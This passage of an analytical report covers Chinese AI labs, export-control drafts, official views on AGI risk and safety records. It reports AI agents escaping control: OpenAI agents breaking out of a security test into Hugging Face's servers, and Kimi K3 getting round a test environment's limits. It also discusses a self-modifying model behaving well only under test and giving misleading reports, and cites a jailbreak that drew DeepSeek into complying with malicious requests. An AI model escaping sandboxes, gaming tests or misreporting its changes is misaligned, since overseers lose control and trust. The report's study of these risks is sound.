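Some people think the shortage helped Chinese laboratories by forcing them to be efficient. DeepSeek's memory-saving version of attention and its cheap V2 model are the obvious examples. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says American companies don't learn to keep costs low: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". He also sees an advantage in being behind, since a follower has more time to look for clever methods.

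But Liang pursues efficiency out of necessity and would much rather have more chips. He said that he had seen no limit to how much language models improve when they are made larger and trained for longer, and that only a lack of computing power stops DeepSeek from going further. The company chooses a model's size based on the computing power it has. More efficient methods let it train a bigger model on the same chips, whereas a richer company can add more chips. He also blamed the shortage for the gap in talent, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less.

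Efficiency multiplies the computing power a laboratory has. If an American laboratory had twenty times as many chips as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek got three times as much out of each chip, DeepSeek would still have only 15% of the American laboratory's effective computing power. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American laboratories can adopt them while keeping their lead in chips.

The shortage should matter least for continual learning, which Liang thinks needs ideas more than chips. But if someone solved continual learning and AI took over much of AI research, a laboratory with twenty times as many chips as a rival could run twenty times as many artificial researchers.

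## Open models, export rules and limits on staff

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best AI models, including those that companies publish openly. DeepSeek and Zhipu want to keep publishing theirs, so the outcome helps show what happens when a company and the state want different things. In October, two ministries drafted export rules that would allow most open releases. Officials have been stricter about foreign buyers and the people who build the models.

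### Why the companies publish their weights

In May 2026, Liang Wenfeng gave his investors three reasons for keeping DeepSeek's models open: openness is part of the company's vision, it is good for staff morale, and the AI market is too large for one company to keep to itself. The last reason follows from his theory of restraint.

He had told Waves in 2024 that engineers are proud when others build on their work, so publishing helps to attract talent and the company loses little by it. He also thought secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology is changing fast, since OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. In his view a company's lasting advantage is a team that knows how to make the next model.

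Tang Jie argues for open models on security grounds. In July he wrote to Zhipu's staff that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, made a similar case in October in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"). Testing a model for dangers takes far fewer chips than training it, so many more institutions can do it if they have the weights. The argument is weaker if the testers find a serious danger, because the developer can't take the weights back.

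A less flattering explanation is that openness suits companies that are behind. Few foreign businesses would send their data to a little-known Chinese company's servers to use the second-best model, but many will try one they can run themselves. DeepSeek and Zhipu have not yet had to decide whether to give away a model that is clearly the best in the world. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large businesses to protect, keep some of their models closed.

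### The meetings in the summer

The first public sign of a conflict was a Reuters report in early July, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Three people told Reuters that officials had met technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, over the previous month. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the NDRC, the planning agency, attended.

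They discussed limits on the most advanced models, closed and open, including some that the companies hadn't yet released. One person said officials also talked about treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and the people Reuters spoke to didn't know whether any would take effect.

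Reuters found a possible model for the rules in a discussion among Chinese legal experts in May, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. The experts proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file some information.
- More advanced technology would need a security review.
- Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could release them only inside China.

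The third tier would have ended open publication of the models that Liang and Tang hope to build. Tang sent his letter in favour of openness three days after the Reuters report. Zhipu had attended the meetings, so Tang must have known what officials were considering, and he may have meant the letter to lobby them as well as to encourage his staff.

Later in July the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). That month, Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai AI conference with a call to encourage open source and sharing. Foreign businesses that depended on Chinese models could not tell which signal to believe. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* said open Chinese models were unlikely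 to disappear, but sensibly advised against continuing to assume that companies would publish every future one.

### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (2026), a draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. According to a commerce ministry briefing from July 2025, companies can't export banned technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export any others as long as they register the contract.

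The ministries want to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. If each gets its own entry, the catalogue will grow by about 30%. The commerce ministry calls this routine, but the 2023 revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, and the 2025 revision removed a net two more. The law firm Han Kun welcomed the 2023 revision as good news for AI companies going abroad.

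The public had until 15 November to comment. The announcement gives no date for the final version. The 2023 revision took about a year to go from draft to final text and became shorter in the process, so the ministries may drop some of the new entries from the current draft.

Yuyuan Tantian's explanation has the most detail on which models the draft would restrict. It mentions three thresholds, without saying whether a model has to cross one of them or all:

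- more than 10²⁶ calculations in training
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- abilities among the ten best in the world

The difference matters because the first threshold is much harder for Chinese companies to reach than the second. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is already over the second, and so is Alibaba's Qwen3.8 if Timewell, a Japanese website, is right that it has about 2.4 trillion. The first threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token the model learns from. The model that DeepSeek hopes to train next, with about 150 billion active parameters, would therefore need about 110 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, several times what developers usually report. A model of the largest American size, with 800 billion active parameters, would need about 21 trillion.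 If a model has to cross all three thresholds, the chip shortage may keep most Chinese models out of the restricted category for now.

Some models would face controls regardless of size. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", two categories in Chinese law for information related to national security. It would also ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious software, and of agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Exports of AI that helps find security holes would be restricted.

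The export ban in the first of these rules applies to models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A researcher told the newspaper that "core large models" are on the banned list. English readers could easily take this to mean China's best models, but a company could build an excellent model without sensitive national data.

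### API access and the transfer of weights

The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this test applies to a model on the restricted list, based on the ministry's published answers to journalists.

| How foreigners use the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Not a technology export |
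| In a light version that runs on a phone or other device | Not a technology export |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Technology export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Technology export that needs a licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Technology export, with an automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the rules |

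ByteDance, which sells access to its best models and keeps the weights, would therefore notice little difference. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would also get automatic licences under the draft. This fits Beijing's policy on chips, since ByteDance and Tencent must keep most of their Nvidia H200s outside the mainland and need to send models there. In its answers, the ministry does not promise the same for computing centres that Chinese companies rent from others.

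Oddly, these distinctions make it easier to give a model to everyone than to sell it to one customer. If Zhipu had an unpublished model on the restricted list and a bank in Singapore wanted to install it on its own servers, Zhipu would have to apply for an ordinary licence. But if Zhipu published the weights worldwide, it would get a licence automatically, and the bank could download them. Officials who wanted to keep the best models secret are unlikely to have written the rules this way.

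### How a laboratory would publish a frontier model

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has finished a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants to put the weights online.

Before 16 October, a laboratory needed to do little to publish a model. If it also wanted to offer the Chinese public a chatbot, it had to file that service with the internet regulator. The export catalogue had no entry for large models, though since 2020 it had restricted "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" and personalised recommendation. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* notes that the ministry added these two entries three weeks after Donald Trump, then in his first term, signed an order against ByteDance. A chatbot might have counted as an interactive interface, but laboratories published their models anyway. Smaller companies were less confident.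 In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of one start-up said they had to guess where the limits were and often held back abroad.

Since 16 October the laboratory has also had to check whether its technology is on the draft list and, if it is, register with the commerce ministry before exporting it. The duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect and covers exports that had already begun. The laboratory has to judge for itself whether the rule applies. An open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, which is one of the situations that require registration.

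The form has fields for the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value of the deal. These fit a factory selling a production process much better than a laboratory offering free downloads to anyone. But the announcement is only a request for information, and it doesn't require the laboratory to wait for permission.

If the draft becomes final without changes, the laboratory would go through these steps:

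1. It checks its training data. If it used core data, it can't publish the weights abroad. If it used important data, it needs a licence.
2. It checks for banned or restricted abilities and uses, such as writing malicious software or finding security holes.
3. It compares the model with the thresholds for size, training and ability. At 2.5 trillion parameters, the model is over at least one of them.
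4. If the model is restricted, the laboratory applies for the automatic licence for open releases. The ministry promises that exporters will mostly be able to go ahead as soon as they file.
5. It publishes the weights. They are now in the public domain, and the export rules no longer apply to them.

Officials' interests and Tang's are most likely to conflict over the second step. A general model that writes good software can usually also find faults in it, and may be able to exploit them. Tang's plan for Zhipu includes a model that searches for security holes. The ministries could treat it as a general model and license it automatically, or treat it as a hacking tool and refuse a license. Officials have safety reasons to be cautious about such a model.

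### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and for licensing their models abroad. According to 财联社, MiniMax's registration covers "some" models it had recently released or was about to release. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a Reuters story, calls this state approval, but the Chinese text says only that the companies carried out the registration procedure. DeepSeek's models had been available abroad for years, so foreign users gained nothing new.

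The quick registrations still show that the procedure can work for an open release. Yuyuan Tantian used them to reassure companies and investors who feared that China was closing the door. It told AI companies to continue business "as usual", as translated by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. An outlet trying to reassure readers would probably choose easy cases, and it didn't say whether any of the registered models was large or capable enough to need a licence under the draft.

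The companies probably influenced the draft, as they had influenced the generative AI rules of 2023. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had kept revising the AI entries over several months and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. It is also possible that the harsh ideas Reuters reported in July were only ever options being considered.

### Manus and the founders who leave

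Companies had less success over foreign ownership. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and travel planning. Its Chinese founders moved the company to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase. According to The Straits Times, the authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws.

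The order shows that a Chinese start-up can't escape Beijing's authority simply by moving its headquarters. It is weaker evidence that Beijing is interested in AGI. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, and had no frontier model for China to lose. It did have skilled engineers and a popular product, but officials may have worried more that other founders would follow its example. Moving to Singapore gave founders easier access to American chips, models and buyers.

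Beijing has since made that route harder. In early June it issued new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. The October announcement also treats a change of ownership as an export. If a foreign company takes control of the owner of a listed technology, the owner has to register the deal beforehand, even if no files or engineers leave the country.

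These rules would affect DeepSeek least, because Liang controls it and doesn't want to sell. They matter more to a company such as MiniMax, which relies on foreign investors. If officials also restricted who can fund AI start-ups, an idea raised at the summer meetings, a young laboratory might have to rely more on Chinese money, including the state's.

### Limits on travel

Officials began to restrict travel by AI staff before drafting any rules for models. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went had to report their plans in advance and describe their meetings afterwards. Some DeepSeek employees had to give up their passports in the same period. By July 2026, according to a headline in The Straits Times, China had expanded its travel curbs "to top AI talent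 at private firms".

Unlike the export draft, these limits have no published text that lists who is covered or how to appeal. A researcher may learn of them only when an employer asks for their passport. The secrecy makes it hard to judge how many people the limits affect. The restrictions at DeepSeek may have been stricter than elsewhere.

Travel limits make sense alongside open weights if officials share Liang's view of where a company's advantage lies. Anyone with the weights of a DeepSeek model can run it, but they can't learn from the weights which experiments failed, how the team prepared its data, or what it plans to try next. A researcher who moves to an American laboratory can take that knowledge along.

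The limits may even help Liang, who considers keeping his team together DeepSeek's only core interest, because foreign laboratories can't easily hire people who can't leave China. But the limits could also discourage Chinese scientists abroad from returning. Someone in the kind of job Yang Zhilin had before he founded Moonshot would now have to consider that they might not be free to leave again.

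### Strategic assets or supervised exports

Observers disagree about what Beijing intends. *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, July 2026) says that China and the United States increasingly regard frontier models as strategic assets to control rather than export freely. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), written after the October draft, takes the milder view that Beijing wants a say in how the technology spreads but isn't trying to stop it.

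For the models themselves, the milder view fits the draft better. The draft offers automatic licences to publish model weights worldwide, including to China's main rival. It also exempts API access, through which foreign competitors can study a model's answers and train their own models on them. A state that regarded weights as a strategic asset would not allow either. The ministry has commercial and diplomatic reasons to be generous. Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and the ministry promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body China has promoted.

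Two arguments support Hsiao's view better than the summer's rumours do. First, the third threshold depends on the ten best models in the world, so it will always apply to the newest and most capable Chinese ones. Second, the ministry has to issue even an automatic licence. An official who sees an application for a model that worries the government can telephone the laboratory before it publishes anything, and few founders would ignore the call. The ministry has also promised to keep adjusting the catalogue, so it could later withdraw the automatic licence for the strongest models.

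Hsiao's description is already accurate for researchers and companies, though. Beijing has undone a $2 billion sale and kept some scientists from travelling, but it has not publicly stopped any laboratory from publishing a model. So far it has guarded the ability to build frontier models much more closely than the models themselves. That policy would make as much sense for a government that feared losing a profitable industry as for one that wanted its own companies to reach AGI first. If a Chinese laboratory applied to publish a model better than any American one, a government trying to reach AGI first would probably want to keep it, while one protecting an industry would probably have little reason to refuse.

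## What founders and officials say about the dangers of AGI

Officials might also hold back a model because they thought it was dangerous. Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control since 2024, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. Founders differ more in how much attention they give the danger. Tang Jie of Zhipu has promised a very large sum for safety research, while Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek spent four hours explaining his plans to investors without mentioning safety.

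### Liang's silence and Tang's warning

According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never come up in Liang's leaked meeting. ChinaTalk suggests that he may worry less than others about where a race could lead, and that he considers AGI worth pursuing for its own sake. His forecast of long, gradual progress with no critical point would also explain the silence, because he could then expect to have time to notice problems and fix them.

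But the funding meeting is weak evidence of what Liang fears, because he had no reason to bring up something that might put investors off. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points out that Liang also co-authored a recent DeepSeek paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". That word could cover ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong file, so it doesn't tell us whether Liang fears losing control of an agent.

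In his July letter, Tang wrote that work on superintelligence must advance together with "superalignment", research on how to keep AI faithful to human aims once it is far more capable than people. He noted that foreign laboratories had delayed the full release of their best models because of the risks. He also argued that once a technology is powerful enough to change civilisation, safety becomes a condition for being allowed to use it. This argument is practical as well as moral, since Zhipu needs official permission for much of what it does.

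The difference may depend on how capable each man expects AI to become. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post about Chinese views of AI risk, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. That could be true of Liang, but it is not true of Tang or Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who both describe superintelligence as the next step.

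Tang wants self-training to let AI advance faster than engineers can work, but those engineers are also the people who would catch a dangerous change. In Zhipu's September experiment, they could review every risky change when a single agent was working on a single piece of software. With thousands of agents, the reviews would slow everything down unless the engineers had much better tools for checking models.

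### What Tang's ten billion would pay for

Tang wants to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. He promised resources on "the ten-billion scale" (百亿级) for it, presumably in yuan, though he didn't name a currency.

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns the words into long lists of numbers. A researcher records these numbers for a huge amount of text and looks for a pattern that appears whenever a particular idea does, such as a fault in a piece of code. The pattern might be a coincidence, so the researcher suppresses it. If the model then misses faults that it used to detect, the pattern is probably part of how it detects them. The researcher then tries to trace how such patterns activate each other, layer by layer, until the model produces an answer.

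A self-improving AI's behaviour can be misleading. Suppose an agent at Zhipu changes its own training code and reports that the change is harmless. The engineers can test the result, but a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. If they knew which internal pattern accompanies deception, they could look for it while the model was writing its report. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and a model that keeps rebuilding itself would make it harder, since patterns found in one version may not carry over to the next.

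Tang also rejects safety measures that developers add after building a model. He wants human ethics, social norms and Chinese law to be axioms in the model's "value function", the part that determines its preferences. Large language models have no obvious place for such axioms, because they learn most of their preferences from examples. Chinese law also includes rules on political speech, so a model built this way would serve the state as well as human welfare.

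Ten billion yuan is more than three times what Zhipu spent on research and development in 2025. It would also use up three-quarters of the money that the company raised in September and did not earmark for self-improvement. Zhipu may find the money elsewhere, but so far it has made a firm commitment only to self-improvement research, which Tang considers risky.

Tang also had a reason to try to impress shareholders. Zhipu's shares rose on the day its first lock-up ended, but DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reports that they had fallen more than 19% by the close on the day before his letter. Reassuring shareholders was probably not his only motive, though, because he promised to spend billions on research with no obvious product.

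### The companies' safety record

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. The signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, to publish by February 2025 a framework for staying below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a Chinese set of commitments, which covers safety teams and testing models for dangerous behaviour.

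The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, rates companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence on more than 30 indicators, from safety testing to whistleblower protection, and gives grades that convert to a score between 0 and about 4. The table shows the results for the Chinese companies and three American ones.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
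|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba | Not rated | D− (0.98) |

By December, Zhipu was level with Meta, so nationality does not fully explain the gap. Companies also score higher on the index for regulating themselves and disclosing what they do. The institute acknowledges that this is less customary in China, where companies answer to a regulator instead. However, all three Chinese companies got an F for their plans to control AI at least as capable as people, while the highest American grade was a D.

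Tests of the models themselves look worse for DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found that when it used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The center isn't neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, but the gap is too wide for bias to explain. DeepSeek had published its own evaluation of R1 the same month and rated it about as safe as GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Both evaluations dealt mainly with people misusing a model.

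In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. This supports Tang's argument that open models help defenders, but Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3 because it is also open.

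### What officials have put in writing

In September 2024, experts guided by the internet regulator, the CAC, published a safety framework that explicitly described losing control of AI. They wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. The third version, from September 2026, refers to a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control.

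The language is much milder in documents that direct ministries. AI Safety in China found that the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only specific dangers listed in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Its drafters wrote far more often about AI's possible effects on jobs. They may have avoided specifics because the plan has to last five years, but they also did not tell officials to prepare for anything like the regulator's scenario.

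China doesn't have a general AI law. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research", almost the same words as a year earlier, and AI Safety in China concluded that no comprehensive law was imminent. On 3 November the NDRC, the planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The NDRC is powerful, but it doesn't pass laws, and lawmakers have so far preferred to add AI clauses to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. They may well do so again.

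Officials at every level agree on the phrase "human control". Xi used it at the Shanghai AI conference in July. According to China's short account of his talks with President Trump in Shenzhen in November, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The phrase commits China to very little, because it doesn't specify which humans should have control or how anyone would check. A government that wanted AGI under the Party's command could use it sincerely, and the CAC would consider a chatbot that speaks freely about Taiwan to be out of control already.

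### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest official warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. Officials read it to learn the current line, and it regularly prints Xi's speeches. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The article also says that advanced agents show signs of continually evolving by themselves, which fits the stronger meaning of 智能爆发, though some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

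Matt Sheehan, in a comment quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author quotes Xi several times but doesn't attribute the warning to him.

The essay is signed Qing Yuan (青原), possibly a pen name, with no affiliation. Party bodies often publish through writing groups that sign with an invented name, as Tsai Wen-hsuan of Taiwan's Academia Sinica explains in an article on the practice. "Zhong Zuwen", for example, sounds like an abbreviation for the writing group of the Party's Organisation Department. The name Qing Yuan isn't as clearly linked to any one body, so the essay can't be traced to a particular ministry or leader. The journal's editors evidently approved of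 it, because they repeated the whole passage in their website's own column eleven days later. The essay is therefore good evidence of what the Party finds acceptable to say, but weaker evidence that the leadership has changed its policy.

### Whether official worry shows belief in AGI

Talk of an intelligence explosion suggests that Beijing may now believe in AGI, since such an explosion makes little sense without machines at least as capable as people. The repeated scenarios in the safety frameworks support this reading, as does a July commentary by Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website, written after the break-in at Hugging Face. Zhong Yan reports Elon Musk's view that AI may escape human control once people achieve 通用人工智能. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, but here it can only mean AGI, because nobody fears that a chatbot will escape human control simply by being general-purpose.

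Governments prepare for many disasters they don't expect, and the 2024 framework says only that the one it describes can't be ruled out. Much of the official worry is also about other countries' AI. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and Zhong blamed the July break-in on lax American policy. Warnings about shared dangers also suit a government that is promoting its own international AI organisation. The *Qiushi* essay, which is about global governance, doesn't contain the term 通用人工智能 (AGI).

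The warnings suggest that Chinese officials don't regard AGI as an American fantasy. But they don't show that Beijing wants to build it, since a government could take the possibility seriously and still spend its money on factory software.

### Whether it will restrain the companies

Beijing has the power to restrain AI companies. It stopped Ant Group's share sale and undid Meta's purchase of Manus, so it could certainly stop a training run. It has also started to write rules for AI agents. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to the user.

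The officials and writers who describe the danger rarely propose slowing down. Qing Yuan wants red lines, along with room for industry to experiment. Zhong writes that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. Beijing dismissed some of September's American warnings as "fearmongering", and Thorbecke reports that it sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks being debated in America, and said its makers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them too.

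China's generative AI rules also don't cover the most worrying work, because they apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that stays inside a laboratory. Zhipu could therefore let a model train its successor for months before it had to file anything with the CAC. The October export draft would restrict only the export of tools that find security holes. China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI companies, although its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. If the promised legislation required laboratories to report large internal training runs, or to pause them when a model failed a test, the worry about losing control would begin to affect how Tang and Liang pursue AGI.

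## How the companies shape competition with the United States

DeepSeek had no state money and no outside investors when it released R1 in January 2025, yet the model changed AI policy in Beijing and Washington. American officials now treat DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot largely as instruments of the Chinese state, and some US measures give the companies more reason to depend on that state.

### The R1 shock

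Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before American technology shares fell. Officials must have invited him before R1 made him famous, probably because specialists already admired DeepSeek's V3 model. On 17 February he attended a larger meeting between Xi Jinping and the heads of private companies.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate thinks Xi's meeting was mainly a signal to private business that the crackdown on technology companies was over. Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the best seats, which suggests that Xi cared more about hardware than about language models. The believer replies that Huawei designs China's AI chips, so its seat could also reflect an interest in AI. The seating is consistent with both views, but DeepSeek received no state investment for well over a year afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a decision in February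 2025 to make it a national AGI project.

The Carnegie Endowment calls the thaw that followed ChatGPT the "catch-up" era, and says DeepSeek's R1 began a "crossroads" era of renewed confidence and a weak economy. This confidence led to both praise and supervision for DeepSeek. Provincial authorities screened its investors and reportedly told headhunters to stop approaching its staff.

R1 also changed some investors' minds. ChinaTalk quotes Allen Zhu, a venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI delusional, as saying that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". A few days after R1's release, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, at an event that Zhipu's Zhang Peng co-chaired. R1 can hardly have prompted the plan, since the bank would have needed more than a few days to put it together. The money is also for robots, new materials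 and biomanufacturing.

President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that it made chip controls more important, because he expected that building AI that outperforms nearly everyone would take millions of chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", also encouraged American open models.

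In March, OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek was state-subsidised and state-controlled. Local authorities were certainly supervising DeepSeek by then, but its money came from High-Flyer. OpenAI also claimed that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The State Council's 2017 plan has the same target date, but it didn't make AGI a goal.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies can supply only with a licence. The department added Zhipu a few days before R1 came out, saying its AI research was advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and wouldn't materially affect its business, because it had mastered every stage of building a large model.

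The department gives a reason for each listing but doesn't publish its evidence. Congress has since tried to strengthen the case. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. It also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge all the evidence. Work for the military would be a good reason to restrict exports to Zhipu. But American AI companies have defence contracts too, so such work wouldn't show that the military or anyone else in the state told Zhipu to pursue AGI.

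In June 2025, OpenAI reported in *Chinese Progress at the Front* that Zhipu was offering governments and state-owned companies in South-East Asia, the Gulf and Kenya their own national language models, ready-made servers built with Huawei, and advice on regulation. OpenAI said Zhipu aimed to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before Western companies could establish theirs. It added that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment and that its leaders often met officials, including Premier Li.

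Much of this is plausible, since Zhipu has state shareholders and sells to governments. But OpenAI competes with Zhipu through a similar service, OpenAI for Countries, and it published the claims in a newsletter for readers in Washington. It didn't explain the $1.4 billion, which is several times the 1.8 billion yuan that three groups of local investors put into Zhipu in March 2025. The total may include earlier investments, or private money from rounds that state funds joined.

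Reuters' *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground* (2025) went beyond OpenAI's newsletter by describing Zhipu as "backed by the Chinese Communist Party". The newsletter had mentioned only state-backed investment and links with the government. Such investment alone does not show that Zhipu works for the state behind it, since the newsletter also says that a fund belonging to Saudi Aramco took part in a $400 million round for the company.

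### Accusations of copying

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A laboratory sends a strong model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar replies. This costs far less than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

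Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that Americans most often associate with the practice.

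DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written, so the underlying model might have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is believable because the web is full of such text, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation, which is about accounts rather than web pages.

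Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers came far too late to shape the main stage of training. They could have helped with the last stage, when developers teach the model to reason and follow instructions. That would fit the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's judgement in *On Kimi K3* that K3 is "somewhat distilled" and is closer to American models in this last stage than in the main one.

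*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3's results on hacking tests well below those of the newest leading models, which The Decoder sees as further support for Kratsios. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a model that learned from their models' answers might be weak at it. However, a model that is less capable in general would also do badly on hard tests.

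The House committee concludes that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, calls distillation "China's campaign" and treats it as one way around the shortage of computing power. The evidence about accounts points to companies but doesn't show that officials directed them, and laboratories short of chips had an obvious reason to distill American models without orders.

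Chinese academics have defended distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a "widely accepted industry technique" and accuses American laboratories of presenting it as a security threat. This is a good answer to objections to distillation in general, but it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

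The table shows four estimates of the gap in months. The first three come from organisations that ran or collected tests, and the last is one commentator's judgement.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
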